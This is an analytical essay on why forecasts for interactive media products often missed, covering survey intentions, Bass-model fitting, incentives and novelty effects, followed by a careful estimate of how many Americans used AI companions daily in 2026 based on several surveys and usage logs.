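Applying Mullins's 30% rule to the 26 forecasts gives the closest comparison. None clearly passes, but five might: Myers's advertising forecast, the GigaOm figure, Bandai's first forecast, the 2005 robot forecast and Gartner's forecast for speakers in the world's homes. The success rate is between 0% and 19%, compared with 37% for technology in Mullins's sample. Including the three ceilings and floors that held raises the range to between 10% and 28%.

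The interactive media forecasts were probably less accurate than Mullins's, but the samples differ too much to be sure. Mullins's analysts took as many forecasts as they could from each document, whereas some of the 26 interactive media forecasts are well known because they failed. Most of Mullins's forecasts also looked more than 20 years ahead, so they could be off by at least six years in either direction and still count as correct, while a three-year forecast has a margin of less than one year.

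The type of claim probably explains part of the gap. Someone who had predicted only that interactive television, virtual worlds, robot pets and talking speakers would go on sale would have been right about all four by Kott and Perconti's test. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, similarly found that Americans had predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technical changes themselves.

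Studies that score forecasts by market size also find lower success rates. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to score. Of the other 33, four (12%) had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 14 had less than $100 million. The magazine missed eight other technologies with sales above $10 billion, including smartphones. Funk took the sales figures from market research firms, including Gartner, so they may contain errors.

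TechCast, which asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, reports much better results. Kott and Perconti cite its average errors as +3 and −1 years for forecasts ten years ahead. However, experts apparently also judged whether the technologies had reached 30%, which is a weaker test than a sales count or household survey.

Sellers outside technology make high forecasts too. *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* examined forecasts for a decade of new medicines in Austria. Most were highly inaccurate, especially for later years, and the errors were usually overestimates.

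## Why the forecasts went wrong

Most of the forecasts were too high, but the size of an error doesn't show its cause. A company that believed a misleading survey could have published the same number as one that wanted to impress investors. Evidence from other products helps tell the causes apart, and it shows that some causes lower forecasts.

### What people say they will buy

Many forecasts start with a survey that describes a product and asks people how likely they are to buy it, from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a study in which 70% to 90% of market research clients regularly used such answers.

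Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, give three reasons why people's purchases differ from the intentions they state in surveys. Some people answer inaccurately because they exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones, or pick the first reply that seems reasonable. Others mean what they say, but then their income or the product's price changes. And some still want the product but never buy it, perhaps because the shop has run out.

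These errors can cancel out for a familiar product, but this is less likely for an exciting new one. Suppose 10% of people say they will buy a car this year. Half of them do, and so do 5% of everyone else, because their old cars broke down. In total, 9.5% buy a car, so the survey was nearly right. Now suppose 60% say they will subscribe to a new service, but only one in six of them does, along with 5% of everyone else. The total is 12%, so the survey was five times too high. There are too few unexpected subscribers to make up for all the people who change their minds.

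Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* describes a survey from the early 1980s in which researchers showed theatre audiences a simulated home banking and shopping service. The results suggested that most consumers would readily subscribe. Several large corporations launched services based on this study, but the public showed very little interest.

Some interactive television forecasts relied on similar evidence. In a 1995 article about Microsoft's plans, preserved by Elon University, Thomas Wong expected people to rent films, buy food and attend classes through their televisions because they said in focus groups and surveys that they would. The writer thought people mostly turned on the television for company, and asked, "who needs interactive background noise?" Thomas Miller of the research firm Find/SVP used surveys more carefully. He reported on a survey of 2,000 households that year,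 but still doubted that older and poorer viewers would pay monthly fees, according to another Elon University record.

Horst Stipp, a researcher at the broadcaster NBC, judged practically all the 1990s forecasts about new television technologies to be wrong, and blamed identifiable mistakes rather than bad luck (Stipp, 2003, *The need for better consumer research to improve new technology forecasts*). In a later interview, he called survey respondents "very bad at predicting the adoption of certain technologies" (Weisler, 2009, *Q&A Interview with Horst Stipp*). When asked what they would like that television doesn't offer, viewers typically ask for more of their current favourites. NBC had reasons to doubt technologies that threatened ordinary television, but all eight interactive television forecasts with a clear direction were too high.

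How well purchase intentions predict sales depends on the survey and the product. *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997) investigated what makes intentions more or less accurate, and Morwitz's later review covers the type of product, people's experience with it and the time between the survey and the purchase. The forecasting textbook chapter *New product forecasting* reports that intentions match behaviour more closely for variations on familiar products than for completely new ones. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that people followed through less often on plans to buy "really new" products than improved versions of existing ones, and that the difference grew over time. People also made fewer long-term plans to buy the really new products, which would offset some of the error.

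Research firms correct for the gap between what people say they will buy and what they do buy. BASES, a sales forecasting service, uses earlier studies that recorded people's intentions and then tracked their purchases. But MarketingProfs, a marketing education site, points out that answering a question about buying intentions makes people more likely to act on their answer. Suppose 40% of people say they will buy a product, and half of such people did so in earlier studies. The corrected forecast is 20%. If only 35% of those who say they will buy it would do so without taking part in a study, true demand is 14%, and the corrected forecast is about 1.4 times true demand.

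Surveys are still useful for products already on sale. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that combining several intention-based methods gave errors about one-third lower than projecting from past sales. Surveys work worst for new kinds of products, but a company launching one has no past sales to project from and may have to rely on a survey anyway.

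### Fitting a curve to the first few years

Once a product has been on sale for a few years, a forecaster can fit an S-curve to the sales. The best-known way to do this is the Bass model, named after the marketing researcher Frank Bass:

new adopters in year t = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

- N is the number of people who had already adopted the product before year t.
- M is the saturation level, the number who will ever adopt it.
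- M − N is therefore the number still to come.
- p is the share of those remaining people who adopt each year because of advertising and other mass media.
- q measures the influence of earlier adopters. It is multiplied by N/M, so word of mouth grows as more people have the product.

At launch N is zero, and pM people adopt in the first year. Sales then rise as word spreads, peak when roughly half of the eventual adopters have the product, and fall as fewer people are left to adopt.

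However, very different values of M, the saturation level, can fit the same early sales. The table applies the formula to an invented device at two saturation levels. In the low case, M is 10% of households, p is 0.02 and q is 0.56. In the high case, M is 40%, p is 0.005 and q is 0.50.

| Year | Households with the device if M is 10% | Households with the device if M is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
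| 2 | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.96% | 0.94% |
| 4 | 1.63% | 1.60% |
| 5 | 2.57% | 2.56% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 16.5% |
| 15 | 10.0% | 36.9% |

After five years the two curves differ by 0.01 percentage points, which a poll of 1,000 households could not detect because its margin of error is about one point. The formula multiplies out to pM + (q − p)N − qN²/M. The first term is the same for both curves, and the second is nearly the same. Only the last term slows growth as the market fills up, and in year five it removes only 0.15 points from the low curve and 0.03 from the high one. By year 15, however, the high curve is 3.7 times the low one.

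Sales on the low curve peak in year eight, about when a forecaster could start to tell the two curves apart. Carey and Elton cite a review in which Bass and his co-authors found that estimates were stable only when the data included the peak in sales, and conceded that by then it is too late to use them for forecasting.

When estimates of M, the saturation level, are wrong, they seem to be too low more often than too high. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted the Bass model to 12 innovations, adding later years step by step. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimate of M rose by about 5% and the estimate of q fell by about 10%. The estimate of M was often close to the number of people who had adopted so far, as if growth were about to stop. In simulations, where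 they knew the true values, estimates of M were up to 20% too low and estimates of q up to 30% too high. Making the model more flexible didn't help, and for six innovations it made the estimates shift even more.

Forecasts can also be too low. If the true saturation level is 40% of households, the fitted model might give 32%. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, used simulations and 12 real data sets to show that the direction of the bias depends on the shape of the adoption curve. When adoption peaks early and then trails off for a long time, estimates of the saturation level start too high and fall as more data arrive.

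The smart speaker forecasts of late 2017 were too high, so the usual bias of the Bass model doesn't explain them. A simpler explanation is that the forecasters may have expected too much of the early growth to continue. Successful products often grow extremely fast at first. Around 1969, Roger Hough of the Stanford Research Institute studied past communication products and, according to Carey and Elton, found growth of at least 200% in the first or second year, followed by a slowdown. Forecasts made before this fast growth will probably be too low, and those made just after it may be too high.

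### Leaving out the chance of failure

A forecaster who fits an S-curve to a new product assumes that it will succeed. Suppose many new services each have a 30% chance of reaching 10 million users, and those that don't will close. A forecaster who publishes "10 million users" for each one will be right about every success, but the forecasts will add up to about 3.3 times the actual total.

Multiplying by the chance of success gives a forecast of 3 million users, which is correct on average but wrong for every service. It is 3.3 times too low for services that succeed and too high for those that fail, which get no users. Carey and Elton note this underestimate for successful products, but doubt it matters much in practice because the forecasts are so rough. They advise publishing the chance of success separately from the number of users expected if the service succeeds.

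They also say they know of no published forecast of a new media product's failure. This slightly overstates the case, since SRI and Forrester both expected little from interactive television in the 1990s. Time Warner's plan was more typical. The company aimed to reach 85% of its subscribers by 1998, apparently without allowing for the possibility that it would close the network.

A company can know the odds are poor and still be right to go ahead with a launch. If a success would earn ten times what a failure costs, the launch is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 10%. Even a very expensive launch therefore doesn't show that the company thought its published forecast was likely to come true.

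### Incentives and publicity

Sellers and research firms both gain from high forecasts. Carey and Elton add that the people who order forecasts usually work for the product's promoters. They also say they know of several cases in which a sponsor suppressed a study because its forecast was low. By the time anyone can check a forecast, the people responsible for it may have changed jobs or retired.

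Selective publicity can make the forecasts the public hears too high even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose five firms forecast 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 million users for a service that will have 10 million. Their average is correct. If sponsors withhold the two lowest forecasts, the average of the rest is 13 million. If newspapers then report only the highest, the public hears 16 million, which is 1.6 times the actual number.

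This is difficult to separate from honest error, but some comparisons help. If the wish for publicity were the main cause, forecasts that companies commission for their own use should be more accurate than published ones. Carey and Elton, who had worked as consultants in the industry, saw no evidence that they were. But the managers who order private forecasts often want the project approved, so those forecasts can have the same bias even without press coverage.

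Forecasters who lose money when they are wrong make a better comparison. Bandai lost money by making too few Tamagotchis and then by making too many, and both errors were fairly small. The UN's errors in its robot survey were also smaller than those of the interactive television companies. The UN had no robots to sell, although a federation representing the robot industry co-published the survey. Bandai and the UN were also making forecasts about devices, which are easier to forecast than behaviour.

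Bernoff, the analyst behind Forrester's $25 billion forecast for interactive television, seems to have believed it, though it may look like hype from a firm that sold research. In *Hey, NBC, no one wants “Shoppable TV”* (2019), Bernoff recalls thinking that the moment had come and that past failures had scared off other analysts. Bernoff had imagined viewers of *Friends* clicking to buy Jennifer Aniston's sweater, and now says the prediction "was off by $25 billion". A later Forrester analyst made similar predictions despite Bernoff's warning, and those failed too.

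Bernoff remembers the $25 billion as shopping alone, but an account from the time split the revenue differently, so the memory may be inexact. Bernoff's explanation is still believable because it is embarrassing and Bernoff had little to gain from it. It also points to a motive other than money, the appeal of seeing what everyone else has missed. But a sincere analyst can work for a firm that prefers to promote bold forecasts. Incentives probably affect which forecasts the public hears about at least as much as what forecasters believe.

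The reasons some forecasts were too high can't explain why others were too low. In the early 1980s, AT&T commissioned a forecast from the consulting firm McKinsey, which expected 900,000 mobile phone subscribers worldwide by 2000. The United States alone had 106 million by then. AT&T left the market and later paid more than $16 billion to get back in, according to Carey and Elton. They blame a failure of imagination, since the analysts apparently thought people would use mobile phones mainly for emergency calls.

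### Counting trial as habit

People use a product more while it is new. Carey and Elton report that this novelty effect can last several weeks, so a 30-minute laboratory test, or even a month's trial at home, can greatly overstate later use. The remedy is to place the product in dozens or hundreds of homes until the effect wears off, but that can take six months or more and cost millions of dollars, and a company with competitors may not want to wait.

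New users can also hide the fact that earlier ones are leaving. Suppose a million people try an app every month, and a fifth of them keep using it after their first month. After a year, 12 million people have tried it. In the twelfth month it has 3.2 million active users, of whom 1 million are new and 2.2 million stayed from the previous 11 months. If nobody new arrives the next month, the number falls to 2.4 million. A forecast based on everyone who had tried the app would be five times the number of lasting users, and even one based on active users would be a third too high.

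Few companies published figures that follow the same users over time. Among the four media, the closest are the figures for Second Life, where far fewer people returned than tried it. Strategy Analytics still expected the active share of virtual world accounts to rise steeply. Smart speaker owners were far more likely than Second Life users to be regular users, but the surveys mix new owners with people who had owned a speaker for years, so they don't show how fast use fell.

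Buyers can make the same mistake about themselves. *The Psychology of Intuitive Forecasts of New Product Utility* (Meyer and Zhao, 2007) reviews evidence for several biases that should, under some conditions, lead people to overvalue technology and buy too much of it. One is projection bias, in which people expect to feel in the future as they feel now, so someone excited by a gadget in the shop expects to stay excited. If this is common, sales forecasts can be accurate even when forecasts of use are not. This is roughly what happened with smart speakers, although low prices also encouraged people to buy them.

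Use doesn't always decline. Forrester's *The Data Digest* describes gadgets that more people adopted after experiencing the comfort and connection they provided. Many people likewise wanted a video recorder such as TiVo only after trying one. A forecaster who automatically cuts every early figure will underestimate products that people need time to appreciate.

### When something else already does the job

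A forecaster can be right that people want to do something but overlook an easier way to do it. In 1998, Wall Street analysts expected 30 million people to be using satellite phones by 2006, but according to Carey and Elton, about half a million were. People did want to make calls away from home, but by the time the satellites were working, ordinary mobile phones served most of the intended customers. Satellite companies had to finalize their designs at least three years before launch, while their competitors kept improving.

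The same thing happened to the "screen phone", a telephone for looking up information online. A telecommunications consultancy forecast in 1995 that 50% to 60% of American homes would have one by 2005. Effectively none did, because people used computers instead. The web displaced GTE's interactive shopping centre in the same years.

One common forecasting method makes this mistake easy: analysts take a large existing market and assume the new product will win a small share of it. Carey and Elton give the example of satellite television in the United States, where 10% of the money spent on cable television and videocassettes would have been $4 billion in 1996. A 10% share sounds cautious, but the calculation doesn't show why customers would leave the services they already have, and the true share may be zero.

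Satellite dishes also sold well where people had no good substitute. In the 1980s they cost $2,000 to $3,000, yet 20% to 25% of households bought one in western states such as Montana and Idaho, which had few local channels or cable systems. An analyst who looked only at the price would have expected far fewer sales in those states. Applying Montana's adoption rate to New York would also have greatly overestimated sales there.

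It is easier to tell afterwards than in advance whether an existing product will keep people from adopting a new one, because people sometimes use both. Many sports fans who watched games online kept watching television, and used the web for games their cable company didn't show. Excluding everyone who already has a substitute would therefore make some forecasts too low. It is more useful to ask what the new product does better and whether people would pay for that. Voice shopping's advantage was that people could order without looking at a screen, which few shoppers seem to have wanted.

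### Waiting for other people

Some products aren't very useful until other people have them. In the 1960s AT&T forecast that there would be a million Picturephones, its telephones with a screen and camera, by 1980 and two million by 1985, but almost nobody bought one. If 1% of homes have a Picturephone and their owners call other homes at random, only one call in a hundred can use the picture. If 50% of homes have one, half of the calls can, so the same device is fifty times as useful.

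Surveys are even less reliable when a product's value depends on how many other people have it. A person asked about video calls will probably imagine calling friends and family who can answer, and may honestly say yes. That answer describes demand once half of all homes have the product, but the company has to start selling it when hardly any do. A product that most people would enjoy can fail because everyone waits for others to buy it first.

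Businesses can also slow adoption. Many analysts assumed that film studios would supply video-on-demand services on the same terms as rental shops. But Carey and Elton report that some studios held back because they feared losing part of the $20 billion a year they earned from DVD sales and rentals, which gave viewers fewer reasons to subscribe.

Among the four media, this cause matters most for virtual worlds. An adult who tried Second Life often had no friends there, while children could join Club Penguin with their classmates. Once a group has joined, the same effect speeds up growth, which may be one reason virtual worlds reached a billion accounts seven years earlier than forecast. This effect can't explain the errors for robot pets or smart speakers, which work well for a single owner.

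It is also hard to tell whether a product failed because too few people had it or because people didn't want it. The later success of video calls suggests that a lack of users was at least part of the Picturephone's problem. People eventually made video calls on phones and computers they had bought for other reasons, so they no longer had to persuade their friends to buy a special device.

### Why some forecasts were too low

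Services that run on equipment people already own can spread much faster than new devices. Carey and Elton call this the "Trojan Horse strategy". Their examples include games and ringtones on mobile phones, and shopping on the web, which came after email and information services. People can come across the new service without looking for it and try it at little cost or risk. The virtual worlds that many children joined were often free and ran on the family computer, so a forecast of their growth based on game console sales would have been much too low.

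Falling prices have a similar effect because they raise the saturation level. Suppose 5% of households would pay $400 for a device, 20% would pay $200 and 40% would pay $100. A survey at the launch price of $400 correctly finds demand of 5%, but a forecast based on it will be eight times too low if the price later falls to $100. The basic Bass model has the same weakness because it keeps M fixed and leaves out price and advertising, though later versions can include them. Amazon sold Echo speakers cheaply, which probably helped make the 2016 ownership forecasts too low.

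New uses can raise the saturation level too. In 1982 people bought personal computers mainly for spreadsheets, so a forecast based on how many households needed spreadsheets would have missed demand from word processing, games and the web. Surveys can't easily correct this because respondents don't know about future uses either. Forecasters also sometimes overlook a whole type of product. The 1999 robot survey, for example, allowed for almost no sales of expensive robot dogs.

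These causes mostly increase how many people own or try a product. Their effect on regular use is less certain, as with France's free but little-used Minitel terminals. A forecaster who underestimated how many people would own or try a product may still have overestimated how many would use it every day.

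## How many people use AI companions in 2026

Published figures for AI companion use among American adults range from 4% to 35%. Much of that gap comes from differences in the surveys' questions and respondents.

### Three American surveys

In July 2025, AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, asked 1,437 adults how often they used AI for eight purposes. Companionship was the least common. Two percent used AI for it almost constantly, 1% several times a day, 3% about once a day, 3% several times a week and 7% less often. The first three groups, 6% of adults, use it daily. *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (AP-NORC, 2025) describes all five groups, 16% of adults, as having "ever" used AI for companionship. But the question was about present use, so someone who tried a companion once and gave up could truthfully answer "never".

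Pew's February 2026 survey produced much lower figures. Gottfried and colleagues asked about purposes only among the 49% of adults who said they ever used a chatbot. Of these users, 8% used one for companionship (4% of all adults) and 20% for emotional support or advice (10% of all adults).

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found the highest of the three figures, 27%, in its May 2026 survey. It counted anyone who used chatbots at least occasionally and had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months.

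| | AP-NORC, July 2025 | Pew, February 2026 | Elon, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "About how often do you use artificial intelligence (AI) for each of the following?" | "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" | "Which ways have you used AI in the past 6 months?" |
| Relevant answers | Companionship | Companionship; emotional support or advice | Seven purposes, from amusement to romantic chat |
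| Who got the question | Everyone | Chatbot users | Chatbot users |
| Population | All adults | All adults | Adults who use the Internet |
| Sample | 1,437, from a randomly recruited panel | 5,119, from a randomly recruited panel | 4,031, from YouGov's online panel |
| Result | 16%, including 6% daily | 4% and 10% | 27% |

Elon's 27% is a share of Internet users, although one page of its report calls them "U.S. adults". The difference is small. If 95% of adults are online and the rest don't use AI, 27% of Internet users is about 26% of all adults.

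The way Elon found its respondents may matter more. Members of YouGov's panel signed up to answer surveys online, and they may use new technology more than other people do. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of adults in another Elon survey, finished the day this one began, had used a large language model in the past week. Pew had found three months earlier that only 49% ever used a chatbot.

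AP-NORC polled Americans about AI again in autumn 2026, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But AP-NORC doesn't seem to have published a repeat of its companionship question, so its 6% figure for daily use is well over a year old. General use of AI has grown since that question was asked. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that, on the panel AP-NORC draws from, the share of adults using AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 19% in August and 21% in November. If daily use for companionship grew at the same rate from August to November, it rose from 6% to nearly 7%, but nobody has measured whether it did.

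### How the wording changes the answer

Pew found 4% and AP-NORC found 16%, even though Pew asked later, so growth in use makes the gap harder to explain. Sampling error is too small to account for it, since the margin of error is about 2.6 points for AP-NORC's 16% and well under one point for Pew's 4%.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the two polls offered different answers. AP-NORC had no answer for emotional support, so a person who had talked to ChatGPT about a divorce could report it only as companionship. Pew offered both answers: 10% of adults chose emotional support and 4% chose companionship, so between 10% and 14% chose at least one, depending on how many chose both. The upper end of that range is within AP-NORC's margin of error.

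The answer options probably raised AP-NORC's figure a little. Pew's respondents could answer only yes or no, while AP-NORC's could choose among five frequencies or "never", and "less often" is an easy choice for something a person has done once or twice.

Pew's opening question may also have screened out some companion users. It named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and someone who talks only to Replika might not think of it as that kind of chatbot. This can't be the main cause, though, because it would explain the whole gap only if nearly a quarter of the people who told Pew they didn't use chatbots were using AI for companionship.

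Elon's 27% figure looks less surprising when broken down by the seven purposes it covers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center published the share of companion users who chose each purpose, and multiplying that share by 27% gives the share of all Internet-using adults who chose it.

| Purpose, past six months | Share of Elon's companion users | Share of Internet-using adults |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 66% | 18% |
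| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The two surveys gave similar results on similar questions, despite their different samples. Elon's 5% for companionship when lonely is close to Pew's 4% for companionship, and Elon's 10% for personal advice matches Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice.

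The table also implies that Elon counted between 10% and 27% of Internet-using adults for something other than amusement. The lower figure is the share who asked for personal advice. In its announcement, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) described all 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. The survey doesn't support that, because the 27% would include a person who had only asked a chatbot for a few jokes since Christmas.

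The same people answered differently depending on the wording. When Elon's 1,000 companion users chose between three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, while the rest called it just a tool or mostly a tool. Later in the questionnaire, 31% said they considered AI a friend. Similarly, 20% chose companionship when lonely from a list of purposes, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chatted with AI just to feel less alone. People tend to agree with statements put to them, which probably explains part of the difference. These two groups make up 5% and 10% of Internet-using adults, and a journalist could fairly report either figure as the share who turn to AI out of loneliness.

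Some people may also hide their use. In June 2026, more Americans thought chatbots hurt than helped people who use them for social and mental health support (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). That could make respondents reluctant to admit such use. However, nearly all respondents in the three surveys answered on a screen rather than to an interviewer, which makes embarrassing answers easier to give. Among people who told Pew they didn't use chatbots, only 3% gave fear of being judged as a major reason.

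### Teenagers and young adults

None of these surveys includes anyone under 18. The best-known figures for American teenagers come from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about media. Of the 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 it surveyed in spring 2025, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

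Pew's figures for the same age group are again much lower. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey in autumn 2025, 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Only 64% used chatbots at all, fewer than the 72% who told Common Sense Media they had used a companion. Some of that 72% may have tried a companion and stopped. Common Sense Media also described companions as digital friends or characters to talk to, and many teenagers probably counted a few minutes with a joke character or a chatbot in a social media app. Only about a third of the teenagers it surveyed had used companions for social interaction or relationships, which can include practising a conversation.

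The 52% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many teenagers rely on AI for company. The 13% figure for daily use is more useful because daily use is rarely accidental, but it still includes teenagers who play with characters for fun.

Young adults use AI companions more than older adults do, but the gap depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, about a quarter of adults under 30 had used AI for companionship, according to Cheddar, compared with 16% of all adults. The poll included only 386 people under 30, so the margin of error for that group is 6.6 points. Since under-30s are a fifth of adults, about two thirds of the people who had used AI for companionship were 30 or older. In Pew's survey, one in five adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the share for all adults. Elon's survey found similar shares at ages 18 to 29 (36%) and 30 to 49 (38%), perhaps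 because amusement and personal advice appeal to both groups.

Estimates of romantic use vary even more. *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a report from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, found that 19% of American adults had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. Among young adults, 31% of men and 23% of women had done so. Elon's figure for romantic chat, about 2% of Internet-using adults, is roughly an eighth as large. Wheatley's question covered any past use, while Elon's covered only six months and would therefore miss most people who tried a virtual girlfriend once out of curiosity. This difference alone would hardly produce an eightfold gap, and the two samples probably differed as well. Elon's figure is the safer starting point for a forecast of regular romantic use.

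The newest figure comes from a Gallup survey of young people's friendships, which reached more than 16,000 young people online across many countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) described the survey in November. A third of respondents said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Like Gartner's "have a second life", this doesn't show how often they use it. The survey also found that 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion had one too.

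### Usage logs and company counts

AI companies can measure use directly, so their figures don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic reported that people sought emotional support, personal advice or company in 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's data, classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play.

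These shares are much smaller than the survey figures, but they count conversations or messages, not people. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations a week with a chatbot, and 3% of those 2,000 conversations, or 60, are emotional. If each person who has an emotional conversation has only one, 60 of the 100 people use the chatbot for support that week. If each has ten, only six do.

A small share of messages can also come from many people because the total is so large. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 1.9% is about 340 million messages. If each person sent 20 such messages a week, that would be 17 million people, or 2.4% of weekly users. If each sent five, it would be 68 million, or nearly 10%. The published shares don't show which estimate is closer.

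The logs can also miss companionship because a classifier sorts conversations by topic. A lonely person who chats with ChatGPT about football every evening is using it for company, but may never mention feelings. Claude conversations are a weak guide to companionship because few people choose Claude for that. Among Elon's companion users, 54% used ChatGPT most and 3% used Claude most.

Dedicated companion apps account for a small share of adults' use of AI for company. In Pew's survey, 3% of adults, or about 8 million people, used Character.AI. Elon's results imply that about 2% of Internet-using adults used it over six months, and only 1% of Elon's companion users used it more than any other chatbot. A forecast that counted only users of companion apps would therefore miss most people who turn to AI for company, because they use ChatGPT or Gemini.

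Character.AI counted about 20 million monthly users worldwide, according to The Decoder. This is roughly consistent with Pew's figure, since it includes other countries and, at that time, many teenagers. It isn't a good basis for a trend, because a later fall in users could reflect the company's November 2025 ban on open-ended chats for under-18s rather than a loss of interest in companions.

Surveys that ask about "companion" products seem to count users of general chatbots too. Verasight found that 35% of adults had tried a companion app, more than ten times Pew's figure for Character.AI. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* reports that 3.4% of respondents to a separate survey in September 2025 had bought or subscribed to a companion AI product in the past 30 days. If that rate applied to all adults, it would be about 9 million Americans, 18 times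 the 500,000 paying users Fortune reported for Replika. Some respondents may have been thinking of a ChatGPT subscription. The figure is also very uncertain, because it represents only 12 of the 353 people who answered.

### Whether use lasts

No major AI companion company seems to publish the share of new users who return after 30 days, which is the figure Shirky wanted for Second Life. None of the surveys above followed the same people over time.

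When asked "How long have you been interacting with AI?" in Elon's survey, 48% of companion users chose one to two years and 17% chose three years or more. The report's chart of these answers is titled "How long the relationships have existed", but someone who began using ChatGPT for work in 2023 and first confided in it last month would be in the three-year group. The survey also included only people who had used AI for one of the seven purposes in the past six months. Leaving out people who tried a companion in 2024 and dropped it would make use look more lasting than it is, even with a correctly worded question.

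How attached users feel is weak evidence of whether they will keep using AI companions. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of companion users in Elon's survey would miss it a lot, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% wouldn't miss it at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6% of Internet-using adults. They are the most likely to continue, though projection bias may affect their answers.

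Experiments that last several weeks mostly don't measure how many people use AI companions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and measured their loneliness, dependence on the chatbot and time with other people. Because participants had agreed to use the chatbot daily, the study can't show how many would have done so by choice, or for how long.

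The answers about frequency show a smaller gap between trying and regular use for AI companions than for Second Life, where about a tenth of those who tried it came back. In AP-NORC's poll, 6 of every 16 people who used AI for companionship did so daily. This comparison makes AI companions look better at keeping users than they are, because people who had already quit could answer "never" and not be counted among the 16. Finding out how many quit would require polling the same people twice, some months apart.

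### A range for daily use

AP-NORC's 6% is the only direct measure of daily use of AI for companionship among American adults, and it may be too high. A third of it comes from the 2% who said they use AI this way "almost constantly", about 29 people in the sample. The same share, 2%, reported using AI almost constantly for shopping, entertainment and making images, so some of these people may have clicked the first column without reading. But AP-NORC removed interviews in which someone gave the same answer throughout every grid, and a devoted companion user could honestly choose "almost constantly", so it would be wrong to discard all of these answers. Excluding them all would lower the daily figure to 4%.

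A second estimate combines Pew's figures with the proportion of daily users from AP-NORC. That proportion is 38% (6 of 16), or 29% (4 of 14) without the "almost constantly" answers.

1. Pew found 4% of adults using chatbots for companionship. If 29% to 38% of them do so daily, daily use is 1.2% to 1.5%.
2. Companionship and emotional support together cover 10% to 14% of adults. The same proportions give 2.9% to 5.3%. This is probably a little high, because people who want advice about a quarrel have less reason to return every day than people who want company.

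Elon's data provide a check on the first result. Of its companion users, 36% used chatbots daily for any purpose, and 29% of those daily users had turned to AI when lonely in the past six months. Since companion users were 27% of Internet-using adults, this group is 2.8% of Internet-using adults. That is an upper limit on daily companionship for loneliness in Elon's sample, because the group includes many people who use a chatbot every day for work and only occasionally for company.

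| What counts as daily use | Share of US adults | People |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship, as Pew asked about it | 1% to 2% | 3 to 5 million |
| Companionship or emotional support | 3% to 5% | 8 to 14 million |
| Companionship, as AP-NORC asked about it | 4% to 6% | 11 to 16 million |
| Any of Elon's seven purposes, by people who use chatbots daily | At most 10% of Internet users | At most about 25 million |

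Between 1% and 6% of American adults therefore use AI companions daily. Under the definition used here, which includes emotional support, about 4% is a reasonable estimate. The definition affects the estimate more than sampling error does, so a forecast that doesn't say whether it includes emotional support can't be checked to within a factor of three. The estimate also assumes that the proportion of daily users hasn't changed since July 2025. It would be too low if people who began using companions for occasional advice now talk to them every day.

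The range for teenagers is wider, from about 4% to 13%. The upper figure is from Common Sense Media. The lower one comes from applying AP-NORC's proportions to the 12% of teenagers who told Pew they had used chatbots for emotional support. Those proportions come from adults, though, and may not hold for teenagers, who spend much more of the day on their phones.

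## Current forecasts of AI companion use

The most detailed public forecast of AI companion use starts from AP-NORC's figure of 6%. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the survey's first results that November. Most other current forecasts are about money, or about things related to companionship that are harder to count.

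### The panel and its question

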